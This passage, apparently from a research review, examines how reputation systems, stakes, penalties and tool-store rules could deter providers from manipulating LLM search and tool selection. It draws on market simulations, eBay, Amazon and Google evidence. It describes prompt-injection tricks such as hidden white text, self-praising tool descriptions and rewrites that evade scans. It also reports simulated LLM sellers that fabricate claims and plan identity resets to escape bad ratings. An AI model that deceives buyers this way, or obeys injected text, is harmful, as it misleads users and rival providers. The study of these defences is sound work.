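Even if sellers do not change their behavior, the penalty can still divert buyers. Suppose a merchant misleads 100 buyers a round and the penalty cuts its sales by 60%. It then misleads 40, though its listing is as false as before. If every rival also fabricates, the other 60 may be misled by someone else. Diversion would also have to start over if the merchant could return under a new name, which was not possible in this simulation.

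*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found a similar gap between buyers and sellers in simulations where consumers hired experts who knew more about the consumers' needs than the consumers did. Most consumers learned to enter the market over 16 rounds, but reputation had no consistent effect on the experts' honesty. Consumers entered when prices were low enough, without considering whether the expert had an incentive to cheat them, so their participation is not evidence that reputation kept the experts honest.

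Merchants might fabricate just enough to stay within an allowance. If half of all misled buyers complained, a merchant could fabricate about 5.6% of its additions without a penalty. When Yang and colleagues told the LLMs to stay just below the allowance, without saying how large it was, the LLMs fabricated 47% to 77% of their additions and lost reputation. More capable sellers than the study's four LLMs, which date from 2024 and 2025, would probably do better. The researchers leave collusion between merchants and buyers who learn from experience to future work.

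### A stake on every claim

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with immediate punishment. Ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. An honest seller earned $4 on a high-quality product and $1 on a low-quality one. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality earned $6, and the buyer lost $4.

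In one version of the market, buyers saw only ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a "warrant" to a claim by staking money on it ($8 for a claim of high quality). A buyer could challenge the claim for $1. If the challenged claim was false, the seller lost the stake and ended up $2 worse off than if it had sold nothing.

A stake's deterrent effect does not depend on δ, because the penalty comes in the same round. It can therefore deter a seller that is about to leave the market or change its name. If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars per product, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above 25%. But this threshold seems too low given the researchers' own figures. Each seller had $18 a round for production, enough for nine fakes or four genuine high-quality products. If the stakes did not come out of the same budget,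 nine staked fakes would earn 54 − 72p dollars and four genuine products $16, so p would have to be above 53% to make cheating less profitable.

The results favoured stakes:

| Per run | Ratings only | Ratings and stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Fakes sold | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

However, it is hard to tell why. The 14 fakes sold in the market with stakes earned their sellers $84, exactly $6 each, so either no seller lost a stake or the totals leave out such losses. If no seller lost a stake, the fakes probably carried none, and sellers were responding to the rules in their prompts rather than to a punishment they had experienced. That is possible, since the prompts set out the payoffs in detail.

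Ratings also could not have much effect in this market. Buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, so a bad rating did not reduce a seller's sales. Profit-maximizing sellers would have sold only fakes and earned a combined $5,400 per run. With ratings only, the GPT-4o sellers earned less than a quarter of that, so they behaved far more honestly than their incentives required. Their prompt did say that a higher rating might attract more buyers, and they may have acted on that.

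The stakes would also have failed against sellers that only wanted profit, because attaching one was voluntary and fakes sold without it. Lei and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that if buyers refused claims of high quality without a stake, honest sellers would attach stakes and cheats would find no customers. If the market had only ratings, such buyers would avoid all products advertised as high quality, and only cheap ones would sell.

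The number of fakes also varied widely between ratings-only markets. It was 46 a run in the main comparison but 132 in the results reported with the seller interviews, a difference the paper does not explain. When the researchers posted news of financial pressure in the sellers' message channel, it was between 7 and 10. With only five runs of each version, the size of the improvement from stakes is very uncertain. Stakes made little difference when the news was of a price war, with 8 fakes a run compared with 10.

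In the interviews, every seller said it would switch to low quality if the current round were the last, as game theory predicts for games with a known end. In 63% of the interviews, sellers said they would take a new identity to escape bad reviews. That question was leading, because it told them they had already committed fraud and their reputation was badly damaged. But sellers could also reset their identity in the market itself, and they did so about once per seller per run.

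### Rewarding facts instead of only penalising tricks

Penalties and stakes make manipulation less profitable. Xu and colleagues also tested their proposal to reward verifiable facts. The platform in their game adjusts its defence only after a rewrite and does not commit in advance to punishing a particular kind of rewrite, so it mostly reacts to manipulation.

Under their scheme, the platform gives each page a suspicion score based on how much the supplier has changed the page and how closely it matches known tricks. It then subtracts credit, up to a cap, for every fact that was already in the old version and is easier to find in the new one. For a pair of headphones, an eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud would earn credit, but "industry-leading" would not. The answer engine then receives the pages, ordered from least to most suspicious, along with a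 warning about the tricks.

The defence needed both the credit and the suspicion score. It had almost no effect after five rounds without the credit, and suppliers collected credit while continuing to manipulate when the suspicion score was left out. Removing suspicious pages stopped much of the manipulation but cut the supplier's visibility in online shopping to about half of what it would have been without rewriting. With the full scheme, its visibility stayed within 5% of that level in all nine combinations of dataset and answer engine.

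The paper's headline measure exaggerates the benefit. It adds the percentage of a rewritten page's visibility that the defence removes to the percentage change in visibility compared with no rewriting. This sum can be positive only if rewriting raised visibility before the defence took effect. The figures for online shopping imply that rewriting raised it by 19% under the full scheme and by less than 1% under a plain warning. The scheme therefore scores higher partly because its suppliers wrote more effective pages.

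Direct ratings of quality are better evidence, and they show a smaller improvement. On a scale from 0 to 1, an LLM judge rated the factual accuracy of the rewritten pages at 0.82 with the full scheme and 0.78 with a warning. Answer quality was 0.52 with the full scheme and 0.51 with a warning.

When Xu and colleagues told the supplier how the credit worked, the scheme did less well but still much better than a warning. The easiest way to earn credit was to make real facts more prominent. But the platform checks facts only against the previous version of the page, so a false claim that was there from the start can also earn credit.

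### What happens to an offender next

The four designs differ in what sellers know about the past, what buyers see, and what a seller can do after misleading someone.

| Simulation | What sellers know about the past | What buyers or the answer engine see | What an offender can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Current listings and the last round's selections | Descriptions only | Continue without a penalty |
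| Yang and colleagues | Their own rating, sales and notes | Listings, with demand depending on reputation | Rebuild its rating under the same name |
| Lei and colleagues | Their own results and ratings | Claimed quality, price, ratings and any stake | Return with a clean rating at no charge |
| Xu and colleagues | The platform's latest defence | Pages in order of suspicion, with a warning | Rewrite the same page again |

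None of these simulations combines a record that affects sales with a way for offenders to start again under a new identity. Yang and colleagues' merchants lose sales when their reputation falls, but they have to keep their names. Lei and colleagues' sellers can take a new identity, but they gain nothing from it because bad ratings do not reduce their sales.

Xu and colleagues' design has a similar gap. A page gets a suspicion score of zero if the platform has no record of an earlier version. A supplier could therefore reset its score by moving the same text to a new page, though it would lose any credit it had earned. The suppliers in the simulation could not do this because they could only rewrite existing pages.

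## Evidence from online marketplaces and web search

Unlike those simulations, eBay has long had both seller records that affect sales and the option for sellers to return under a new account. They can register again at any time, but their new score starts at zero. Amazon, TripAdvisor and Google also have years of experience ranking offers and pages from strangers, many of whom try to manipulate the ranking.

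### What an established name is worth on eBay

In the early 2000s, eBay buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after an auction. Each listing showed the seller's net score, the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured what this score was worth with the help of John Swanson, a co-author and vintage postcard dealer who had a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating.

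Swanson set up seven new seller identities and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots. He used a random device to choose which lot in each pair to sell under his established name, and sold the other under a new one. The lots in a pair appeared two weeks apart, and buyers got the same service either way.

Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his established name and 56% under the new ones. After accounting for unsold lots, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical lot of $15. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more. Some of the premium may come from buyers' own experience with Swanson rather than from his public score. Customers who had left him feedback made up 17% of the bidders on lots under the established name, compared with 11% on the others.

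The premium gives a rough estimate of what it costs a dealer to start again under a new name. If a new name needed 100 sales to earn the same premium, changing names would cost the dealer about $120 in lower prices, plus some lost sales. The dealer could make as much by taking payment for eight $15 lots and sending nothing. The cost of changing names may be higher, because the new identities' first dozen or so positive ratings did not measurably raise their prices. Resnick and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the premium is large enough to deter cheating, since they do not know how often a seller could cheat before losing a good name.

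In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new identities and left each one or two complaints that the item was not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs of lots, one lot in each pair under an identity with complaints and the other under one without. The identities with complaints sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, a difference well within chance, and prices did not differ measurably either.

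Buyers had good reason to care about even one previous problem. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no previous problems received a neutral or negative rating on 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with exactly one previous problem. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score, which a single complaint hardly changes. They cite a finding that the percentage of negative ratings began to affect prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. A seller's record can deter misconduct only if buyers use it when choosing. An LLM platform can avoid this failure because its ranking software can apply a provider's whole record to every selection.

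### After the first bad rating

A complaint seems to matter more to a seller whose business is growing. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) followed eBay sellers and found that weekly sales growth dropped from 5% to −8% after a seller's first negative rating. If those rates lasted for ten weeks, a seller with 100 sales a week would end up with 43 a week instead of 163. The study is observational, so part of the drop may come from whatever caused the complaint, such as the seller no longer trying.

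Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Cabral and Hortaçsu think that this is because sellers changed, making less effort to protect a reputation that was worth less once damaged. They reached this view after testing another possible explanation, that buyers become harsher once they see that somebody else has complained. A student compared the first and second complaints about sellers without knowing which was which, and judged the second nastier in 51% of cases, no different from chance.

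A mild penalty such as demotion makes the threat of exclusion a weaker deterrent afterwards, because it lowers the provider's honest profit (π in the exclusion condition). A platform that demotes an offender could compensate by checking it more often or by letting it earn back its old position.

Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Game theory predicts this rise in negative ratings if sellers privately know they will soon leave, although a failing business might also cut corners without planning to leave. In an earlier working paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu point out that sellers who leave may return under a new identity. They also describe how sellers can build up a good record by buying things, which worked because eBay combined the ratings users received as buyers and as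 sellers.

### Bad experiences that never reach the record

Sellers on eBay received negative ratings only about 1% of the time, but a larger share of buyers may have been unhappy. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) notes that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Some buyers had reason to fear that sellers would retaliate with a negative rating of their own. When eBay stopped sellers from doing this, the overall quality of the marketplace improved.

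Nosko and Tadelis, whom Hui and colleagues cite for this bias, proposed in 2015 that eBay treat missing ratings as information about a seller. Their measure divides a seller's positive ratings by its total sales instead of its total ratings. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and get no negative ratings, but the first gets 80 positive ratings and the second gets 50. Both have 100% positive ratings, but the new measure gives them 80% and 50%.

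In an experiment on eBay, buyers whose search results favoured sellers with high scores on this measure were more likely to return and buy again. Nosko and Tadelis explain that many buyers blame eBay as a whole after a bad purchase, much as buyers in the laboratory feedback market blamed honest sellers for what others had done. A platform that steers buyers away from bad sellers therefore protects its own business and that of good sellers.

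Neither buyers nor sellers saw the measure, which makes it harder to manipulate. But secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a seller who does not know why its sales are falling has little reason to behave differently. The LLM merchants in Yang and colleagues' simulation kept fabricating claims in this situation.

### Buying praise and attacking rivals

Some Amazon sellers pay for good ratings. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) sent research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruit reviewers. On a given day there were about 23 such groups, averaging 16,000 members each. A recruit buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, the seller also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. The assistants identified roughly 1,500 products whose sellers recruited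 reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020.

Once sellers began recruiting reviewers, the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled, the average rating in those reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and estimated sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. Sellers also cut prices and advertised more, so the reviews may not explain the whole increase. To isolate the reviews' effect, He and colleagues used a short period when Amazon deleted reviews on a large scale. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before this purge got no lift in their ratings but otherwise followed the same pattern as the rest. The comparison showed that the fake reviews themselves significantly increased sales.

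After the recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, and average ratings ended up below where they had been before. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings two months later were one-star. These figures suggest that the new products in this market were especially bad, although some theorists had proposed that good new products might buy reviews to get past buyers' initial distrust.

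Amazon deleted about 43% of these products' reviews, compared with 23% for similar products that the researchers had not seen recruiting reviewers. It took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. Faster deletion would have reduced the gain, but deletion is not a punishment in the repeated-game sense, because it removes the review without penalizing the seller's future business. He and colleagues did not see Amazon ban sellers or remove products for manipulating ratings, and the products kept their improved search rankings for months. The researchers suggest that Amazon could make fake reviews highly unprofitable by lowering a product's search ranking when it deletes the reviews.

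Detecting fake reviews may not be the main obstacle to stopping them. According to a researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews*, sellers who buy fake reviews have to get them from a relatively small number of people, so the same reviewers turn up on many of the products. This clustering can identify those products with high accuracy, without anyone judging whether a particular review sounds sincere. A tool store could look for the same pattern among the accounts that praise its tools.

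Fake reviews can also target competitors. In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) looked for such reviews of 2,931 hotels in medium-sized and large American cities. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through its site in the previous six months. Faking a review was therefore much cheaper on TripAdvisor.

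Mayzlin and colleagues compared each hotel's ratings on TripAdvisor and Expedia, and tested whether the gap was wider for hotels whose neighbours had more to gain from cheating. This method did not require them to identify individual fakes. A hotel within half a kilometre of an independent hotel with a small owner had about six more fake negative reviews on TripAdvisor than an isolated hotel, which is a lot given that the average hotel had only 30 reviews with one or two stars. Independent hotels with small owners also had about seven more fake positive reviews than chain hotels with large owners. These estimates assume that TripAdvisor's and Expedia's users do not differ in how much they like independent hotels or the hotels near them.

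Mayzlin and colleagues predicted that large owners would cheat less, because a fake review helps one hotel while the penalty can affect all of them. When a manager at the Clare Inn in Ireland was caught asking for favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group. One company in the study owned 41 hotels. If a provider in the earlier exclusion example had 41 listings, each earning 100 a day, it would lose 41 times as much if the platform excluded them all, so exclusion would deter gains of up to about 41,000 a day instead of 999. Small owners may also cheat more because they keep the profit from a fake review, whereas an employee of a large company gains little from one and risks getting into trouble.

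Expedia's rule made fake reviews more expensive, but the Amazon sellers got around a similar obstacle by paying for real purchases, so each fake review carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label. Requiring a purchase still has some value, since the seller has to give away a product for each fake review. It would do much less to prevent fake reviews of a free software tool, because the provider's own accounts could call the tool thousands of times at almost no cost.

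### Demotion and seizure in web search

Web search is the closest precedent for LLM search, because the search engine does not handle the sale and anyone can publish a page. Google's automated systems lower the ranking of pages they classify as spam, and its staff can also demote a site through what the company calls a manual action. Google notifies the site's owner of a manual action, and the owner can fix the problem and submit a reconsideration request explaining what has changed. After an automated demotion, the owner cannot submit a request and has to clean up the site and wait for Google's systems to recognise the improvement, which Google says can take months.

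A manual action therefore resembles a suspension that ends when the offender complies. This gives owners who made a mistake or whose sites were hacked a way back, but even a few weeks outside the results is costly for an established business. A spammer who can move to another domain loses much less. It is hard to find out how often spammers do this, partly because, as Bevendorff (2024) notes, search companies reveal little about their efforts against spam.

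The best evidence comes from researchers who collected search results themselves. For *Search + Seizure*, Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) monitored Google results for sixteen kinds of luxury and fashion goods over eight months. They recorded 2.8 million manipulated results, which led to about 7,500 shops selling counterfeits, and identified 52 campaigns. One campaign could promote more than ninety shops and thirty brands.

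The campaigns worked through some 27,000 "doorway" sites, which ranked well in searches and passed visitors on to a shop. Many of these sites showed Google's software different content than they showed people, a trick known as cloaking. In one version, a script filled the browser window with a counterfeit shop. Google's software did not run the script, so it read only the keyword-stuffed page underneath. The white text that Nestaas and colleagues put on their camera page also exploited the difference between what people see and what software reads.

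Google could demote the doorways, and brand owners could ask a court to seize a shop's domain. Wang and colleagues conclude that these measures had limited impact, and the costs help explain why. A new domain cost a few dollars, while seizing one in court could cost 50 to 100 times as much. The campaign could register a domain within minutes and have it ranking well within a day. Brand owners had to find the site, file a claim and wait days or weeks for a judge, so they usually collected hundreds or thousands of domains before filing a case.

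A counterfeit handbag that cost $20 to make sold for $250, so one sale would pay for 46 new domains at $5 each, before other expenses. In the exclusion condition with re-entry, e would be only 5, and no amount of detection could deter a gain of more than $5 a day. Seizing domains one by one therefore cannot deter the campaign, and enforcement has to target something the campaign cannot replace so easily.

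Campaigns could also hack an existing site instead of registering a new domain, and so benefit from the good reputation its owner had built with the search engine. Many hacked sites showed the counterfeit shop only to visitors who came from a search, so the owner, who went to the site directly, noticed nothing. From 2010, Google marked such sites with the warning "This site may be hacked" to deter users and give owners a reason to clean up. But the warning typically appeared only on a site's home page, while the search results that led to the shops were often for other pages on the site.

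In *Juice*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Wang, Savage and Voelker infiltrated a network of hacked websites that its operator used to manipulate search results. They found that the network was modest in size and that few sites joined or left it. This suggests that search engines were not demoting its sites quickly, because the operator would then have had to keep replacing them.

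### Renting a trusted site's reputation

A provider can also legally pay for a place on a trusted site. In Google's standard example, an educational website publishes another company's reviews of payday loans so that they rank better than they would on that company's own site. Google calls this "site reputation abuse" and began to penalise it in May 2024. Some publishers argued that they supervised their partners' pages closely, but in November 2024 Google clarified that supervision makes no difference if the main purpose is to exploit the host's ranking.

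In the theory of trade in names, a seller no longer cares what happens to a good name after selling it. But a host that rents out its name keeps it, and suffers if Google demotes its pages. Holding the host responsible gives it a reason to turn away bad tenants, just as a hotel group has to worry about the conduct of each of its hotels. But newspapers also routinely earn income from such partnerships, by publishing voucher codes and product reviews supplied by other firms. Some of these pages are useful, and a reader may not care who wrote them.

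In November 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into the policy under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to treat other businesses fairly. The Commission said it had indications that Google was demoting news publishers' pages when they carried content from commercial partners, and was concerned that this restricted a common and legitimate way for publishers to make money. It aimed to finish within twelve months, and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for violations. Google called the investigation misguided, arguing that the policy protects users from low-quality results and that a German court had already dismissed a similar complaint.

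A large platform may have to justify its rules to a regulator, especially when they affect firms that compete with it for advertising, as newspapers do with Google. The models of exclusion leave this out and assume the platform is free to punish anyone it suspects. Regulatory oversight puts some check on the abuses that worried Milgrom and colleagues in their model of the law merchant, but it also makes penalties slower and riskier in doubtful cases, where a platform has to distinguish manipulation from ordinary marketing.

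### Whether anyone notices the harm

Marketplace records depend on buyers knowing when they have been cheated. Someone who buys a postcard can see whether it arrives and matches the description. A traveller who stays in a dirty room knows that the five-star reviews were wrong, and can say so. Disappointed customers eventually exposed the fake reviews on Amazon in this way, bringing the ratings back down.

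A user who asks an LLM for a camera, by contrast, may see nothing to complain about. If a hidden instruction keeps a better camera out of the answer, the user may buy the inferior one, find it adequate and never learn about the other. A record based on satisfaction would count that sale in the manipulator's favour. Nosko and Tadelis's measure would not help either, because it treats buyers' silence as a sign of a bad experience, and these satisfied buyers have no reason to withhold feedback. The platform would have to look for the manipulation itself, for instance by checking whether the answer changes when it removes the suspect text.

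Web search has always had a milder form of this problem, because a search engine shows several results that users can open and compare. An LLM that names one product, or calls a tool without mentioning it, gives users less to compare, and they may not know whom to blame for a bad result. Part of the premium in the eBay experiment may have come from customers who remembered Swanson and came back to him. People who never learn which tool answered their question cannot favour or avoid its provider next time.

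Tools have one advantage over web pages because the platform can often see what a tool returns, as Tang and colleagues point out, and so can check some claims without waiting for a complaint. A recommendation from an LLM search engine often leads to a purchase on another website, so the platform may never learn whether the customer was satisfied or even bought anything.

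## What deployed LLM platforms and tool stores show

A tool store can deter manipulation if it detects the manipulation, links it to an identity that the provider cannot easily replace, and then selects that provider less often. The stores' published rules show how far each store is set up to do this. These rules are weaker evidence than the marketplace studies because they describe what a platform may do, not how often it acts.

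OpenAI's directory lists plugins, which can combine tools with written instructions called skills. Anthropic's directory lists plugins and connectors, its name for MCP servers that users can link to Claude. The MCP Registry, an open catalogue of public servers launched in preview (Model Context Protocol, 2025), mainly supplies data to other stores. Google Search has no listings to approve, but its spam rules also cover generated answers.

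In the table, "not stated" means that the platform's rules for developers do not settle the point.

| | OpenAI's plugins | Anthropic's connectors | MCP Registry | Google Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Verified person or business, plus proof of control over the server's domain | Paid Claude plan and verified contact details | Proof of control over a GitHub account or domain | None needed to publish a page |
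| Review before listing | Automated checks, then a review team | Automated scan, with human review of some | Limits on length and format | Automated spam systems |
| Changes after listing | Daily scan, with flagged tool changes held back | Tools can change without resubmission | Not stated | Systems reassess pages over time |
| Removal | At any time, for any reason | At any time, for any reason | For illegal content, malware, spam or a broken server | Demotion or removal for spam |
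| Appeal | Yes | Not stated | Public request on GitHub | After a manual action |
| What affects later selection | User satisfaction may improve placement | Number of accounts, and the review label | Left to other stores | Ranking and spam systems |
| Role of complaints | Not stated | Can lead to removal | Can lead to removal | Users can report spam |

### Who stands behind a listing

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes two identity checks. The provider verifies its identity as a person or a business, and the directory displays the verified name. If the plugin uses a server, the provider must also prove that it controls the server's domain by publishing a code there. OpenAI has therefore identified the owner of any server that supplies a manipulative tool description in its directory, which makes framing a rival for manipulation much harder than on the open web.

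The checks do not show whether the same people ran another company that OpenAI has already removed. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) provide for closing the accounts of repeat infringers of intellectual property, but contain no similar clause for repeated manipulation. In its plugin guidelines, however, OpenAI warns that misrepresentation, hidden behaviour or attempts to game the system may lead to removal "from the program", which suggests that a penalty could reach all of a provider's plugins. Large providers would then have more to lose, as with the hotel groups on TripAdvisor.

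The terms also mention minor charges for verification and reserve the right to charge for submissions later. A minor charge would deter few offenders from returning. In the earlier exclusion example, a new name had to cost about 5,000 to deter an offender who gained 50 a day.

Anthropic asks for less, though it does ask for a company name and website. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a connector, except on team and enterprise plans, where an owner has to do it. The directory policy requires developers to control the domains their software connects to, but Anthropic does not require the technical proof of ownership that OpenAI and the MCP Registry do. A connector's web address in the directory is permanent, and changing its display name requires another review. An offender therefore cannot quietly rename a listing, but it may be able to open a second account and submit a new listing.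 Anthropic's rules do not mention checking for links between accounts.

In the MCP Registry, a server's name begins with a GitHub account or a domain, so only whoever controls example.com can publish under that name. Model Context Protocol presents this as a source of trust and accountability. The name shows where a server comes from, which prevents impersonation, but a new GitHub account is free and a new domain costs a few dollars, so a publisher can easily start again under a new name.

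OpenClaw can hide or remove what an account has published on ClawHub, a store for skills and plugins used with the OpenClaw assistant. It can also ban the account or take away its right to publish.

### Installed users as collateral

Changing its name may set a tool provider back more than these checks suggest, because the new name starts without users. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT automatically uses a user's installed plugins when they are relevant to a request. A provider therefore needs the user to install its plugin, and then needs ChatGPT to choose it from the installed plugins each time. A provider that returns under a new name has to persuade users to install its plugin again.

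Suppose a plugin earns 100 a day and a replacement would take 100 days to build up the same number of users at a steady pace. If the plugin were removed, the provider would lose half of its profit over those 100 days, or 5,000. That is just enough to deter a gain of 50 a day in the earlier example, without a waiting period or deposit. This works only if removal also cuts off existing users and the provider cannot direct them to the new plugin.

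A provider with few users has no such collateral. In *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, several developers reported almost no traffic. One had about 50 users a day, and a later post reported a fall to one or two. Developers with successful apps have less reason to complain there, so the thread does not show what is typical. But these developers would lose very little if their apps were removed.

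The stores' commercial rules also limit what honest providers can earn. OpenAI's plugins may sell physical goods, but not subscriptions or other digital products, and may not carry advertisements. Anthropic also bans advertising and sponsored content in its directories. These rules weaken the threat of exclusion against a provider that wants something other than sales, such as users' data, because its honest profit falls while its gain from manipulation stays the same. They need not weaken the threat against a provider that manipulates to increase sales, because they also reduce what it can earn from the extra selections. If the rules halve both its honest profit and its gain from manipulation, the exclusion condition gives the same result as before.

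### Checks before and after approval

OpenAI's review before listing is the most demanding of the four. The provider of a plugin with a server has to supply five test prompts that the plugin should handle, three that it should not act on, and a video of the tests. Reviewers may also need a test account. The three prompts that the plugin should not act on could expose a trick that worked for Faghih and colleagues, advising the LLM to call a function whenever possible. But the provider writes the prompts, so it can choose ones that no LLM would send to its tool anyway.

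After publication, OpenAI scans the server daily. If a scan flags a change to an existing tool's description, ChatGPT keeps using the last approved version, and a new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. A provider that passes review with a plain description therefore cannot replace it with a manipulative one the next day unless the scan misses the change.

Holding back an update prevents the harm but hardly punishes the provider. The plugin stays in the directory, and the provider can correct the text and request another scan. OpenAI also shows the provider what the scan found and suggests asking ChatGPT or its coding assistant Codex for a fix. This helps honest developers correct mistakes, but manipulators can also use it to learn which wording to avoid. If each manipulative rewrite independently had a 10% chance of passing, a provider that tried ten would have about a 65% chance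 of getting at least one through.

A store could discourage this by counting how often it has held back a provider's updates and giving frequent offenders the stricter scrutiny that Hu recommends. OpenAI's instructions for developers do not mention such a count.

Anthropic scans each new connector automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Its systems may then select connectors that are especially useful to Claude's users for a closer review, in which people test every tool. Those that pass get a "Verified" label, which providers cannot apply for. Anthropic says that the label is neither a security audit nor a guarantee of performance, and that a developer can change a connector's tools after the review.

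A provider can change a connector's tools by updating its own server, without resubmitting the connector. Claude reads the new definitions the next time it connects. One version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* says there is "no scheduled re-review". But Anthropic promises ongoing reviews in its directory policy, so it may check connectors at irregular times or after complaints. Edits to the directory page, which people read before connecting, need a reviewer's approval, so that text is more tightly controlled than the tool descriptions Claude reads afterwards.

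Anthropic treats plugins more strictly than connectors. It validates and scans each new plugin version from the provider's code repository, and the directory keeps serving the last published version if the new one does not pass. Anthropic can do this because it can inspect a plugin's files before users receive them, whereas a connector runs on the provider's own server.

That difference also limits what OpenAI's daily scan can detect. An email tool could pass review, work properly for a year, and then start sending a copy of every message to its developer without any change to its name, description or inputs. A scan that compares definitions would find nothing, and users would still see their emails arrive. The tool's good record would increase the harm, because more people would be using it by then. A store would have to test the tool's behaviour repeatedly, and even that might fail if the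 harmful step took place entirely on the provider's server.

Neither label solves this problem. OpenAI gives its own "Verified" badge to plugins from selected developers after reviewing their quality, reliability and usefulness. Such a badge probably raises what a provider can earn by behaving honestly, which gives it more to lose. But the badge also brings in more users, and the threat of exclusion may not deter the provider from exploiting them all at once.

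Model Context Protocol advises those who use the MCP Registry's data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The registry leaves security scanning to the services that host the software and to the stores that copy its listings. It removes some manipulation as spam, such as listing the same server under several names or filling a description with marketing copy for an unrelated product. But it keeps low-quality servers and servers that duplicate what others do, so a provider could make slightly different copies of a tool and argue that each is a separate product. An exaggerated description would also be hard to remove under these rules if the tool roughly matched it.

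### Popularity is not a record of honesty

Anthropic's directory ranks connectors by how many different Claude accounts sent their server any message in the past 30 days, and Anthropic shows providers their rank on a dashboard. Each account counts once, even if it calls a tool a thousand times, so a provider cannot raise its rank by calling its own tool repeatedly from one account. It would need many accounts, but each would only have to try to connect, because the count includes accounts that never finished signing in.

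The dashboard also shows how many accounts used a tool, how many calls it received, and how many of those calls ended in an error. These figures are closer to a record of performance, but Anthropic's definition of the rank does not include them. Even an error rate would not reveal a tool that returns the wrong data, like the mislabelled seller database in Tang and colleagues' market.

A ranking by use can reward manipulation. If a false description attracts users, they improve the connector's rank, which attracts more users. Suppose each extra user gained by manipulating today brings half an extra user tomorrow, a quarter the day after, and so on. A day of manipulation then earns about twice its immediate gain in total, so the largest immediate gain that the threat of exclusion can deter is about half what it would otherwise be. The effect reverses if users notice that something is wrong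 and leave, because the ranking counts only 30 days of use.

An established provider also has a high rank to lose, so the same ranking can deter it from manipulation, but only if the store detects manipulation and would remove the provider for it.

OpenAI has published less about how it chooses which plugins to show. When it opened submissions, it was experimenting with suggesting apps based on the conversation, usage patterns and users' preferences (OpenAI, *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). Its terms don't guarantee any particular ranking. On the developer forum, a participant who appears to work for OpenAI described the directory listings as "fairly manual" at the time. Developers there complained that the category pages never changed and favoured well-known brands.

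Those developers wanted user ratings, rankings based on actual use, and a small amount of guaranteed traffic for new apps. Ratings could add information about conduct, though they would attract fake reviews, as on Amazon. Guaranteed traffic would help honest newcomers show what their apps can do, but it would also give an excluded provider a reason to return under a new name, as an optimistic bandit algorithm does. A store could limit this abuse by offering the traffic once per verified business instead of once per app, as long as businesses were hard to duplicate.

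Developers also asked OpenAI to explain what determines visibility. Keeping the formula secret makes a ranking harder to manipulate but weakens deterrence, as with eBay's hidden measure of seller quality. Without revealing the formula, a store could still announce that confirmed manipulation will lower a plugin's placement for a stated period.

### When users make the choice

Anthropic also reduces the reward for manipulation by having Claude show the options and let the user pick when several connected apps could handle a request. Anthropic's *How Claude suggests connected apps* gives the example of a user who has connected both Booking.com and TripAdvisor and asks for help planning a trip. It also states that Claude takes no payment for recommendations and that the order of the apps reflects what is likely to be useful.

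The gain from manipulation could be much smaller under this rule. In Wang's tests, praise raised a tool's share of calls from about half to as much as 96%. If Claude had shown users both tools and they had chosen each equally often, the praised tool's share would have stayed at about half, and its provider would have gained nothing. T would then be no higher than R, so honesty would not depend on repetition.

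Manipulative text could still persuade the LLM to leave a rival off the list or to put it second. The rule is also more practical for a person booking a hotel, who can reasonably look at two apps, than for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls while writing software and cannot stop to ask each time. Before a user has connected anything, Claude can suggest any connector in the directory, including those with only a Community label.

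### What removal takes away

Anthropic may remove a listing for reasons including user complaints, so complaints can affect later selection. Anthropic does not say in its terms how many complaints it takes or whether it checks them first. If it does not check them, a rival could easily complain about an honest provider.

Anyone who knows the web address of a connector removed from Anthropic's directory can still add it as a custom connector. But Claude never suggests custom connectors, and Anthropic says that only a directory listing makes a connector discoverable inside Claude. An offending provider therefore loses the customers it would have gained through Claude, but may keep many of its other customers if it has its own website and a loyal customer base.

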